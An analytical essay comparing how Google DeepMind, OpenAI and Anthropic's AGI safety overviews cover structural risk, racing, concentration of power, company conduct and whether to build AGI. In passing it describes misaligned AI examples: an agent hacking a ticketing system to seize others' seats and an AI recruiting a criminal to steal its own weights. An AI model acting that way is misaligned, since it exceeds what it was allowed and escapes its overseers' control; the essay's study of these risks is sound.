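# What AGI safety overviews written by AI developers leave out

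## What developers' safety overviews are and how they sort risks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks. Each of these three has published an account of how it plans to do so safely. A safety overview is an account of this kind that covers the developer's whole approach to the risks of advanced AI, rather than one model or experiment.

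The longest overview is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and 28 colleagues, which runs to 145 pages according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*. Shah and colleagues cover only what they call severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole. They name four possible sources of such harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They exclude mistakes because they think these are much less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks because they consider them "a much bigger category" that is much harder for an AI developer to address.

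The paper is about keeping AGI from damaging humanity, but it leaves out a kind of harm that it describes as large and difficult. The omission may be a sensible division of labour, or it may serve the interests of a company that sells AI. Readers cannot tell which from the paper alone, partly because developers publish several kinds of document and do not put everything in one.

### Overviews, frameworks, system cards and essays

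Anthropic published its overview, *Core views on AI safety*, first, on 8 March 2023, soon after it began to deploy its Claude models. It starts from two sources of risk: the difficulty of building systems that reliably do what people want, and the disruption that rapid progress would bring to employment, economies and the balance of power. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. In Google DeepMind's paper, released on 2 April 2025, Shah and colleagues call Anthropic's overview the closest thing to their own discussion.

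Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also from 2025, is a borderline example of a safety overview. The company's Alignment Science team asked its members for open problems and called the result a "tasting menu". It covers only technical research, so readers can infer very little from what it omits. Outside critics have wanted more of the fuller overviews. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz called on the other major developers to write their own.

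A safety framework has a narrower job. It is a company policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. The company picks the capabilities in advance, for instance the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models and adds security or limits on access when one of them gets close. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, credits the frameworks with concrete mechanisms of this kind, but notes that they often leave implicit how the company defines risk and why it chose a given threshold. Samadi, in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, lists the versions in force in mid-2026:

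- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3, effective 26 May 2026
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, published 17 April 2026
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, last updated 15 April 2025

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies that published safety frameworks in 2025. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophe, but Nvidia's and Cohere's stress risks in particular domains, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Frameworks now also have a legal side. In another document, METR (2025) traced the parts of a framework to the European Union's Code of Practice and to SB 53, a Californian transparency law. The Future of Life Institute reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as American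 and European deadlines approached, but judged that these still had "weak teeth".

A system card describes a single model, usually at release. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, traces the process from a concern about a capability to its appearance in a system card or risk report. The stages are thresholds, evaluations, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure. A risk without a threshold has no obvious place in this process, so there is little reason to expect a system card to discuss, for example, competition between developers.

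Essays by executives cover more topics and commit the company to less. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described an intense commercial and geopolitical race and proposed an American standards body that could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among developers. Axios called the essay a personal manifesto in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The essay also appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for writing about AGI. On 16 September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported the platform's launch in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. A notice on the site says that its essays should not be taken as Google's official view, with no exception for Hassabis's.

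The line between personal and company views is less clear at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind*, published on OpenAI's own site, Pachocki (2026) writes as the company's chief scientist about extreme concentration of power and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He gives some views as his own, using "I", but elsewhere speaks for the company as "we", and at one point promises that it will withhold further scaling as needed.

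### Sorting risks by who means harm

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally having an AI system do harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, gives the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

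"Knowingly" has an unusually wide meaning here. Shah and colleagues count a harmful output as misaligned if the system produced it for an intrinsic reason, meaning one present in the system or its training, that the developer would not endorse. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a detector to find it in the system's internal activity. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned, even though it has no long-range plan.

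A mistake is harm that the AI system causes unknowingly. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a power cut because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.

Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not prevent it. One of the paper's examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. Other writers call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over their roles.

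The overview sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks or loss of control, because that determines the remedy. A developer can counter a hostile user by guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse and restricting access. A hostile AI system calls for better oversight during training and, in case that fails, the precautions a company would take against an insider it does not trust. When there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering can address much of the risk. Structural risks have no standard remedies and often need new norms or institutions, with a different response for each risk.

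Nobody intends harm in either a mistake or a structural risk, so Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by time. A mistake comes from a short run of outputs, during which the surrounding society stays roughly constant, while a structural risk builds up over a period long enough that people could, in principle, have stepped in.

The authors also say that their areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. In their example of overlap, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They would combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment in this case.

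Google DeepMind's definitions also leave at least one gap. Misuse and misalignment both mean harm against the developer's intent, so if a developer's leaders deliberately used their own AI to harm other people, that would be neither. It would not be a mistake either, and it would not be a structural risk because a change in one party's behaviour would prevent it. OpenAI's wording has no such gap because it counts as misuse any human application of AI that violates laws and democratic values, including the developer's own. There is no reason to think that Google DeepMind's researchers left the gap on purpose. It follows from using the developer's intent as the standard, which is a natural choice for a developer's engineers.

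### Where "structural risk" comes from

The term is older than the overviews, and its meaning has shifted. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* objected to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. The causes, they wrote, often lie further back, in the incentives and environment that technology creates.

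They gave the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking train timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so the example fits neither heading.

Their other main case does look like an accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an over-sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of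 cutting the project, and better sensors would not have removed that pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew two questions from such cases: how AI changes the structures in which people make decisions, and how existing structures change what people do with AI. They wrote that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same even if one agent behaved differently. This test appears almost unchanged in the 2025 definition, and Dafoe is one of the Google DeepMind paper's thirty authors.

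In 2019 structure was a perspective to apply alongside misuse and accident, and one event could have both a technical fault and a structural cause. By 2025 structural risk had become a separate area, which a paper can set aside. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that its boundaries would be vague and that writers should say when they use the term this way. If a developer rushes out an unsafe model for fear of a rival, and the model then knowingly does harm, the harm belongs under misalignment, but the rush has no obvious place among the four areas. Shah and colleagues mention races between developers in a separate passage on governance, which they also put out of scope.

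The newer usage also involves blame, since the 2025 paper treats structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault. Rohin Shah, its first author, had made the same connection years earlier in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To Shah, "accident" suggested that somebody should have dealt with the problem, as people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX, while "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber case fits this poorly, because a risk can have structural causes and still involve people who are at fault. The engineers acted under pressure, but they switched off the brake, and somebody at Uber created the pressure.

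### Five matters and three levels of coverage

A comparison between companies needs questions that do not depend on one company's headings. Five matters will serve.

Structural risk is the broadest of them. Racing is competition in which developers cut safety effort for fear that a rival will overtake them. It overlaps with structural risk but needs separate attention, because every developer that writes about the race is also in it. Concentration of power means a small group, whether a company, a government or a faction, gaining lasting control over others through AI. Another is the conduct of the company that wrote the document. Matuschak, in notes on Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, found that overview unpersuasive partly because it doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself, all of which would push towards going faster.

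The remaining question is whether to develop the technology at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, raised it in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, the obvious course is to wait until someone knows how to build it without causing extinction.

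A subject is absent from a document that does not mention it, named in one that mentions it without analysing it, and treated in one that analyses it and proposes a response. Google DeepMind's publications include all three levels of coverage for economic inequality. The subject is absent from Dragan and colleagues' announcement. Shah and colleagues name it, remarking in part of a line that growing inequalities can make a democracy harder to run. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper on the company's list of publications, treats it by assessing twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures and recommending a phased strategy around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. "Absent" can therefore describe a document but not a developer, since someone who read only the announcement might wrongly conclude that the company had ignored inequality.

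An author's own statement of scope does not determine the level either. Shah and colleagues put mistakes out of scope, but by the measure used here mistakes still count as treated, because the paper spends about two pages on how they could lead to severe harm and proposes four ways to reduce the danger: making systems more capable, not deploying them where the stakes are extreme, automatically checking actions before they take effect, and releasing systems in stages.

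## What the overviews treat, name and leave out

Google DeepMind's paper is the easiest overview to measure because it is long and has a detailed table of contents. The main text runs from page 15 to the conclusion on page 108. Shah and colleagues spend about 14 of those pages on countering misuse, 38 on countering misalignment, five on the benefits of AGI and one on structural risks. The other developers' documents are too short and loosely organised to measure this way, so comparisons between companies have to be based on what each document contains.

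### Google DeepMind's paper

The paper covers jailbreak resistance, which means stopping users from tricking a model into answering requests it has learned to refuse, in about one page. It covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in ten. The chapters on countering misuse and misalignment make up more than half of the main text, and another nine pages earlier in the paper describe those two risks.

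Space is a crude measure, since technical methods take a lot of explaining. But structural risks get only a page because the paper leaves the search for solutions to future work. That page contains a definition, eight examples with references, and a remark that better alignment techniques would at least help people carry out whatever solutions they choose. The paper is open about this limit. Its title includes the word "technical", and it describes governance as "equally if not more important".

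The paper is narrowed further by covering only severe harms. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can handle most other risks by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear. Acting too early can backfire, and they cite airline deregulation as a case in which looser rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. Severe harms are the exception because even one would be too damaging to wait for. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

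The paper sets no exact threshold for severe harm. A self-driving car crash does not count, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, while the permanent destruction of humanity clearly does. The paper leaves everything in between for society to judge, including its examples of structural risk, which "may or may not count as severe harm". But it sets structural risks aside because of how hard the problems are, so they would presumably stay out of scope even if everyone agreed that they were severe.

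The paper also limits its scope to AI systems up to what it calls Exceptional AGI, which performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defers the new risks that superintelligence would bring, although its authors see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level. It justifies this limit by assuming approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Under this assumption, a developer can test its methods at each step and needs to plan only a few steps ahead.

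This assumption concerns the size of the steps, not how quickly they come. The paper treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, which would produce better AI systems and still faster research. Developers might then pass through many steps in very little calendar time and reach superintelligence before anyone had done the deferred work. The problem looks closer than it did in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, like many AI companies, was pursuing this kind of self-improvement and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

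Google DeepMind has not replaced the paper. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend it as the best place to read the overall vision of their team, the main group at the company working on technical approaches to existential risk. The team now also wants to prepare for near-future Gemini models that drive AI research directly. An independent survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, lists the paper as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda. The paper is therefore both a technical team's plan and the closest thing the company has to a full account of its approach. Its omissions matter more when it is read as the company's account than as the team's plan.

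### OpenAI's three categories of failure

OpenAI's post of 2025 is only a few pages long, but it covers a wider range of harm. OpenAI includes risks that already exist and risks that affect a single person, as well as irrecoverable losses for humanity. It describes three categories of failure:

- Human misuse includes censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda and scams.
- Misaligned AI is behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. One example is an AI system that acts for its user with unintended bad consequences, so the category takes in much of what Google DeepMind calls mistakes.
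- Societal disruption is the harm that rapid change can bring, such as social tension, inequality and shifts in dominant values. OpenAI adds that authoritarian regimes could pull ahead of democratic ones if they make better use of AGI.

Societal disruption is close to structural risk, though OpenAI defines it by its effects and Google DeepMind defines structural risk by its causes. OpenAI's post treats disruption as equal to misuse and misalignment, but none of the five principles in the rest of the post is specifically about it. The principles are embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. Most of the detail under them concerns testing, layered safeguards, alignment methods that improve as models do, and ways for people to supervise AI systems.

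A few passages come close to offering a remedy. OpenAI writes that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on the trade-offs, which leaves most of the work to others. It also funds research on democratic input, but that research covers how AI systems should behave rather than who gains or loses from them.

Its most practical response is iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models, partly to give society time to adapt. This should help if the main danger is surprise. It would do much less about inequality, because people may see a gap widening and still be unable to close it. Iterative deployment is also how OpenAI brings its products to market, so using it as a response to disruption requires little extra from the company.

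Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, dated 24 February 2023, had also argued for gradual release, but combined it with measures that would bind OpenAI or its competitors. It cited a clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting other organisations instead of racing them late in AGI development. OpenAI had also capped its shareholders' returns so that the pursuit of profit would not tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It wanted independent audits before new systems were released, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

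None of these measures is in the 2025 post. Some of them no longer describe the company. In October 2025, OpenAI added a note to *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) to warn readers that its information about the company's structure was out of date.

### What Anthropic's research list drops

Anthropic built its 2023 overview around uncertainty about how hard safety will be. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main risks are more serious versions of present problems, along with widespread automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should develop one. Anthropic's task would then be to collect the evidence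 and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

Anthropic writes that if alignment proves easy, it may turn to helping policymakers with structural risks, because they would then be among the biggest risks left. But it also writes that social disruption could be catastrophic in its own right and could make it harder to build AI carefully. On that view, structural risk matters just as much when alignment is hard. Anthropic had already begun some work on it in 2023, when one of its six areas of safety research was societal impacts, including economic ones, and the other five were technical.

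The overview also discusses the company's own behaviour. Anthropic argues that useful safety research requires the most capable models, and accepts that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It describes several steps in response. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate the models.

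The research recommendations that Anthropic published on 10 January 2025 leave out almost all of this. They cover how to measure capabilities and alignment, understand a model's reasoning, monitor AI systems, supervise systems that are smarter than people, resist attacks and remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

Of the five matters, the list covers only structural risk, in its last item. The Alignment Science team at Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive as many interacting AI systems, which could fail through poor coordination even if each one were aligned with human values. It suggests restrictions and incentives that adapt to the agents' observed behavior, by analogy with how good governance eases similar problems in human society. This fits the definition of structural risk, but the item covers only interactions among AI agents and not the companies and governments that deploy them.

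The 2025 list leaves out racing, concentration of power, the company's own conduct and the question of whether to build. These omissions don't mean that Anthropic had lost interest in those topics. It wrote the 2023 overview to explain its strategy and goals as the public became more aware of AI, and the 2025 list for researchers looking for useful technical problems. Its policy page links to separate proposals on catastrophic risk and job losses, and to a paper on competition between the United States and China.

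Anthropic also links its policy writing to its safety plans. In the 8 July 2026 change log of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it says that its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for governments, fulfilled an earlier goal to produce a roadmap for policymakers. Readers who want to know Anthropic's whole approach therefore have to read several documents.

### Broader documents in 2026

The nearest thing to a new overview from OpenAI is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan that the company's chief executive and chief scientist signed on 8 June 2026. Unlike most overviews, it returns repeatedly to the danger that a few companies, governments or individuals will hold most of the power that AI brings. It proposes spreading access widely and calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. It gives alignment only a few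 sentences and does not mention misuse, so it is also narrow.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes the call for coordination as somewhat awkward beside OpenAI's own goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. The two are in tension because a successful automated researcher would speed up the development that the new organisation might have to slow. Altman and Pachocki have a partial answer, since they think people will not make enough progress on alignment without AI systems to help with the research.

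On 30 November, OpenAI published another proposal, for shared safety standards. *People must remain in control of the future* opens with a case for continuing to build AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also presents commercial competition as a protection against concentrated power, whereas the June plan presents competitive incentives as something the world needs to coordinate against. The two positions are compatible, because competition could spread power and still weaken safety, but neither document alone covers both effects.

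Anthropic's broader writing in 2026 is similarly scattered. On 4 June the company published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the report supports keeping the option of a slowdown open, but Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the proposal came days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, had already set out to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them, but that is a personal essay on his own website.

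### The five matters compared

The table below codes six documents using the three levels of coverage. Building AI already implies that a developer thinks it is worth building, so a document counts in the last column only if it raises the possibility of not building it. Several of the codes are close calls.

| Document | Structural risk | Racing | Concentration of power | Company's own conduct | Whether to build |
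|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | treated | treated | named | treated | named |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | treated | named | named | treated | treated |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | treated, for AI agents only | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | named | absent | named | named | absent |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | named | named | named | absent | named |
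| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | named | treated | treated | named | absent |

On structural risk, OpenAI's 2025 post rates only "named" because it does not explain how iterative deployment would reduce inequality or social tension, though a generous reader could rate it "treated" for proposing that gradual release. In 2023, OpenAI had at least added support for regulation, an experiment with a universal basic income, and the idea of slowing down so that society could adapt. Altman and Pachocki also rate only "named". They write about resilience, meaning arrangements that help society withstand disruption, as seat belts and traffic laws helped it cope with cars, but they do not identify the disruptions or the arrangements.

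The code assigned to Google DeepMind's paper for racing is based on a short passage about governance, which only begins to offer a response. Shah and colleagues observe that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a careless one races ahead, and they hope their paper will help build consensus on standards.

OpenAI's 2025 post warns about authoritarian regimes pulling ahead, but this concerns who wins a competition rather than what developers neglect to win it. If anything, it is a reason to hurry. Zvi complained of a related gap. He predicted intense competitive pressure to remove the features that keep people in control of AI agents, and asked what OpenAI's plan was. Anthropic did warn in 2023 that races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. But Matuschak found no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, and the warning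 is hard to count as an analysis without one.

Google DeepMind's paper mentions concentration of power in its account of misuse. AI could give more power to whoever controls it, because a bad actor who can automate a task needs fewer human helpers. The paper's defences against misuse would make it harder for an outsider to gain power this way, but would not stop somebody who already controlled the developer, so the topic is coded "named" despite the many pages on misuse. OpenAI's 2025 overview is also coded "named" because of its references to censorship and surveillance and its passage about authoritarian regimes.

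The codes for the company's own conduct are the most open to dispute. Anthropic's 2023 overview counts as "treated" because the company examines a dilemma in its own strategy and describes what it has done about it. But Matuschak's objection about incentives still stands. Two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety. It attributed the disagreement to different expectations about how AI would progress and did not examine its own motives.

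Google DeepMind's overview is coded "absent". No heading in its table of contents concerns the company's incentives or record. The closest measure is a limit on how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority, which protects against a rogue employee but not against a bad decision by the company.

Shah and colleagues note that AGI could do no harm if nobody built it, but reject this option because it would mean giving up the benefits. They spend five pages on those benefits but do not estimate the risk to set against them or describe the evidence that would justify stopping, so their discussion of whether to build AGI falls short of "treated". In 2023, OpenAI dismissed a permanent halt in a single sentence as neither possible nor desirable.

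In its 2025 post, OpenAI accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits. Its suggested responses include restricting the model to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. All of these apply to a model that already exists. Altman and Pachocki would allow for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Only Anthropic's 2023 overview includes a condition under which nobody should build very advanced AI, and a role for the company if that condition holds.

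The claim that developers' overviews consistently confine themselves to misuse and misalignment is therefore false. Both documents from 2023 at least name all five matters, and the plan from June 2026 gives more attention to power and competition than to technical safety. The claim is more accurate for 2025. Of the fifteen codes for that year's three documents, only the one for AI agents in one document is "treated".

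The 2025 pattern is based on only three documents, and mainly on two of them, because Anthropic's list had a deliberately technical purpose. The documents are also hard to compare, because a very long paper is much more likely than a short post to mention a topic in passing. "Named" is therefore weak evidence of attention from Google DeepMind, and "absent" is weak evidence of neglect by OpenAI. The table has no Google DeepMind overview from 2023, so it can't show whether that company's coverage also narrowed. Findings from three companies also can't be generalized to Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

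The evidence better supports the narrower claim that in 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI described a broader set of dangers than they planned for. Both companies set out detailed measures against misuse and misalignment, but wrote that the wider social risks would need action from others.

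## The case for keeping a technical overview narrow

A technical team can have good reasons for leaving the wider social risks to other people. Shah and colleagues give several in Google DeepMind's paper. Others come from what happened when companies published plans for society in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's reasons

Grouping risks by remedy works well for misuse, because much of what a developer builds to stop users from getting help with a cyberattack also works against those who want help with a biological weapon. It is much less useful for structural risks. The paper's examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious and deserve ethical treatment. It is hard to imagine one chapter addressing all of these, and a technical paper that tried would probably do it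 badly.

New norms or institutions are also hard for one company to create, and people disagree about what they should achieve. Almost everyone wants to stop terrorists from getting help with a weapon, but people agree far less about how much inequality is too much. Shah and colleagues write that deciding what counts as a solution may require "a broader political discussion".

Although the authors rate governance at least as highly as technical work, they expect alignment research to help regulators. If developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can hold models to what the paper calls "fuzzy specifications". For example, a law might require an AI financial adviser to act in its client's best interests, which no list of rules can fully define. The law would achieve little if developers did not know how to train a model to comply.

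These are good reasons for a technical paper not to attempt a solution to structural risks. They are weaker reasons to leave out what the developer itself could contribute to one, as the paper's handling of misuse shows. Shah and colleagues keep misuse in scope even though they accept that no developer can prevent it alone, since an attacker can switch to a competitor's less secure model. They describe at length what one developer can do, and even suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences outside the company, for instance by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure.

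A defender of the narrow scope could reply that partial measures help more against misuse than against racing. Each safeguard denies attackers one good model even if other developers lag behind, whereas a company that holds back in a race may fall behind a less careful one. That is a fair point about racing, but it doesn't apply to a rule about who inside the company may use its most capable models and for what purposes, because a developer can adopt such a rule by itself.

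The argument that alignment helps regulators is also limited, because alignment helps whoever sets the target. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a fully automated drone army that would obey unlawful orders, whereas trained soldiers would be more likely to object. That army could be perfectly aligned with the person commanding it. Better alignment would therefore make it easier both to carry out a good policy on concentration of power and to concentrate power.

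### The risk of overreach

Another argument for a narrow overview is about legitimacy, and it goes further than anything in Google DeepMind's paper. Nobody elected an AI company to decide how society should share wealth or limit political power, so a company that published its own answers would be claiming an authority it does not have. OpenAI makes a similar point in its Principles for National Security Partnerships, writing that it "is not elected" and that democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

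The reaction to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas released on 6 April, shows that the worry about overreach is realistic. Critics attacked it from opposite directions. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews, a free-market critic of regulation, found a "custodial attitude" towards the public and objected to tying AI companies more closely to government. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) accused the company of trying to "consolidate the policy imagination". In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, Nemitz (2026), a former director at the European Commission, saw a conflict of interest in asking the companies that stand to profit most from AI to help design the rules.

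But these critics wanted different things. Crews wanted much less intervention of the kind OpenAI proposed, while Salvaggio and Nemitz wanted OpenAI to do more itself. The paper recommends structured ways for the public to influence alignment, and Salvaggio pointed out that OpenAI could start on this immediately, without waiting for governments. Nemitz wanted the company to stop opposing binding safety laws. Salvaggio's and Nemitz's complaints would remain even if OpenAI stopped publishing ideas about society.

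The legitimacy argument therefore gives companies a reason to be modest when they prescribe for other people, but much less reason to keep quiet about themselves. The national security principles in which OpenAI says it is not elected also list uses it will not support, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment. A company does not need a mandate from voters to turn down a customer, although a refusal can be an exercise of power when few other companies sell anything comparable.

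### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

Another defence is that companies cover the missing subjects in other documents. OpenAI's April paper and Amodei's June 2026 essay are good tests of this because both are broad and come from companies that have also published safety overviews.

OpenAI's paper is 13 pages long and contains more than two dozen suggestions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). On the economy, it suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxing automation. A Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. Benefits for displaced workers would expand when measures of disruption passed a set level and shrink as conditions settled. On safety, OpenAI proposes audits, incident reporting and playbooks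 for containing dangerous AI systems that have already been released. It also wants clear rules on how governments may use AI.

This is enough to count structural risk and concentration of power as covered. OpenAI even names itself in a warning, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), that economic gains may concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". The proposals about companies' own conduct are less substantial. For example, OpenAI recommends that frontier developers become public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose alongside profit. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI already has this structure, so it would have to change little to follow the advice. Nemitz found no mention of antitrust enforcement or of the imbalances of power that AI companies are creating.

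On whether to build superintelligence, OpenAI says the transition to it is already beginning and that it strongly believes AI's benefits will far outweigh its challenges. The published accounts of the paper contain little about the race between developers. Salvaggio mentions a proposed global network of AI institutes with shared protocols, which might help developers coordinate, but neither Salvaggio nor Nemitz describes a measure aimed at the race itself.

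Amodei's essay is more specific about regulation and proposes treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework on job losses alongside the essay, and Amodei says the company intends to back them with substantial funding.

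For workers, Amodei suggests wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains. To limit state power, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop government agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

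Structural risk and concentration of power therefore count as covered here too. Amodei includes companies among the possible culprits, citing the East India Company as a precedent, and argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He writes only a little about Anthropic's own conduct. He offers its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one example of a check, but does not assess how well it works.

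The essay does not discuss developers cutting safety work to keep up with each other, though mandatory tests for all of them would reduce the benefit of doing so. It also does not discuss whether to build AGI. The proposed government power applies to releasing a model rather than training it, and Amodei leaves the question of slowing development to a later essay.

Amodei also argues that rules written before a danger is clear tend to miss it, which could support keeping an overview narrow. In Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary framework, he writes, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of compliance effort. For this reason, the company mostly supported transparency laws until recently. But he now worries that the first government actions are at least a year behind the technology, so waiting for clearer evidence has had a downside too.

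Other companies' policy documents differ widely. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. Google proposes a new regulator, funded by industry and supervised by government. Developers would self-certify to it before releasing significantly more capable models. Meta rejects review before release and does not mention external audits. For Microsoft, the comparison relies on a 2023 blueprint. When an overview omits a subject, readers therefore can't assume the company covers it elsewhere without checking that company's other documents.

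Google's proposal also weakens the point about new institutions. A developer can't set up a public regulator by itself, but it can design one and argue for it. Companies can also build private institutions. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in October that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves.

### What the policy documents commit companies to

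Even a policy paper that covers the right subjects may have no effect on the people who build the models. OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the April paper mainly for policymakers in Washington (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and followed them up with discussions, research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Its public policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) lists containment playbooks among the more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider, but neither the paper, the follow-up work nor the agenda requires OpenAI's engineers to do anything differently.

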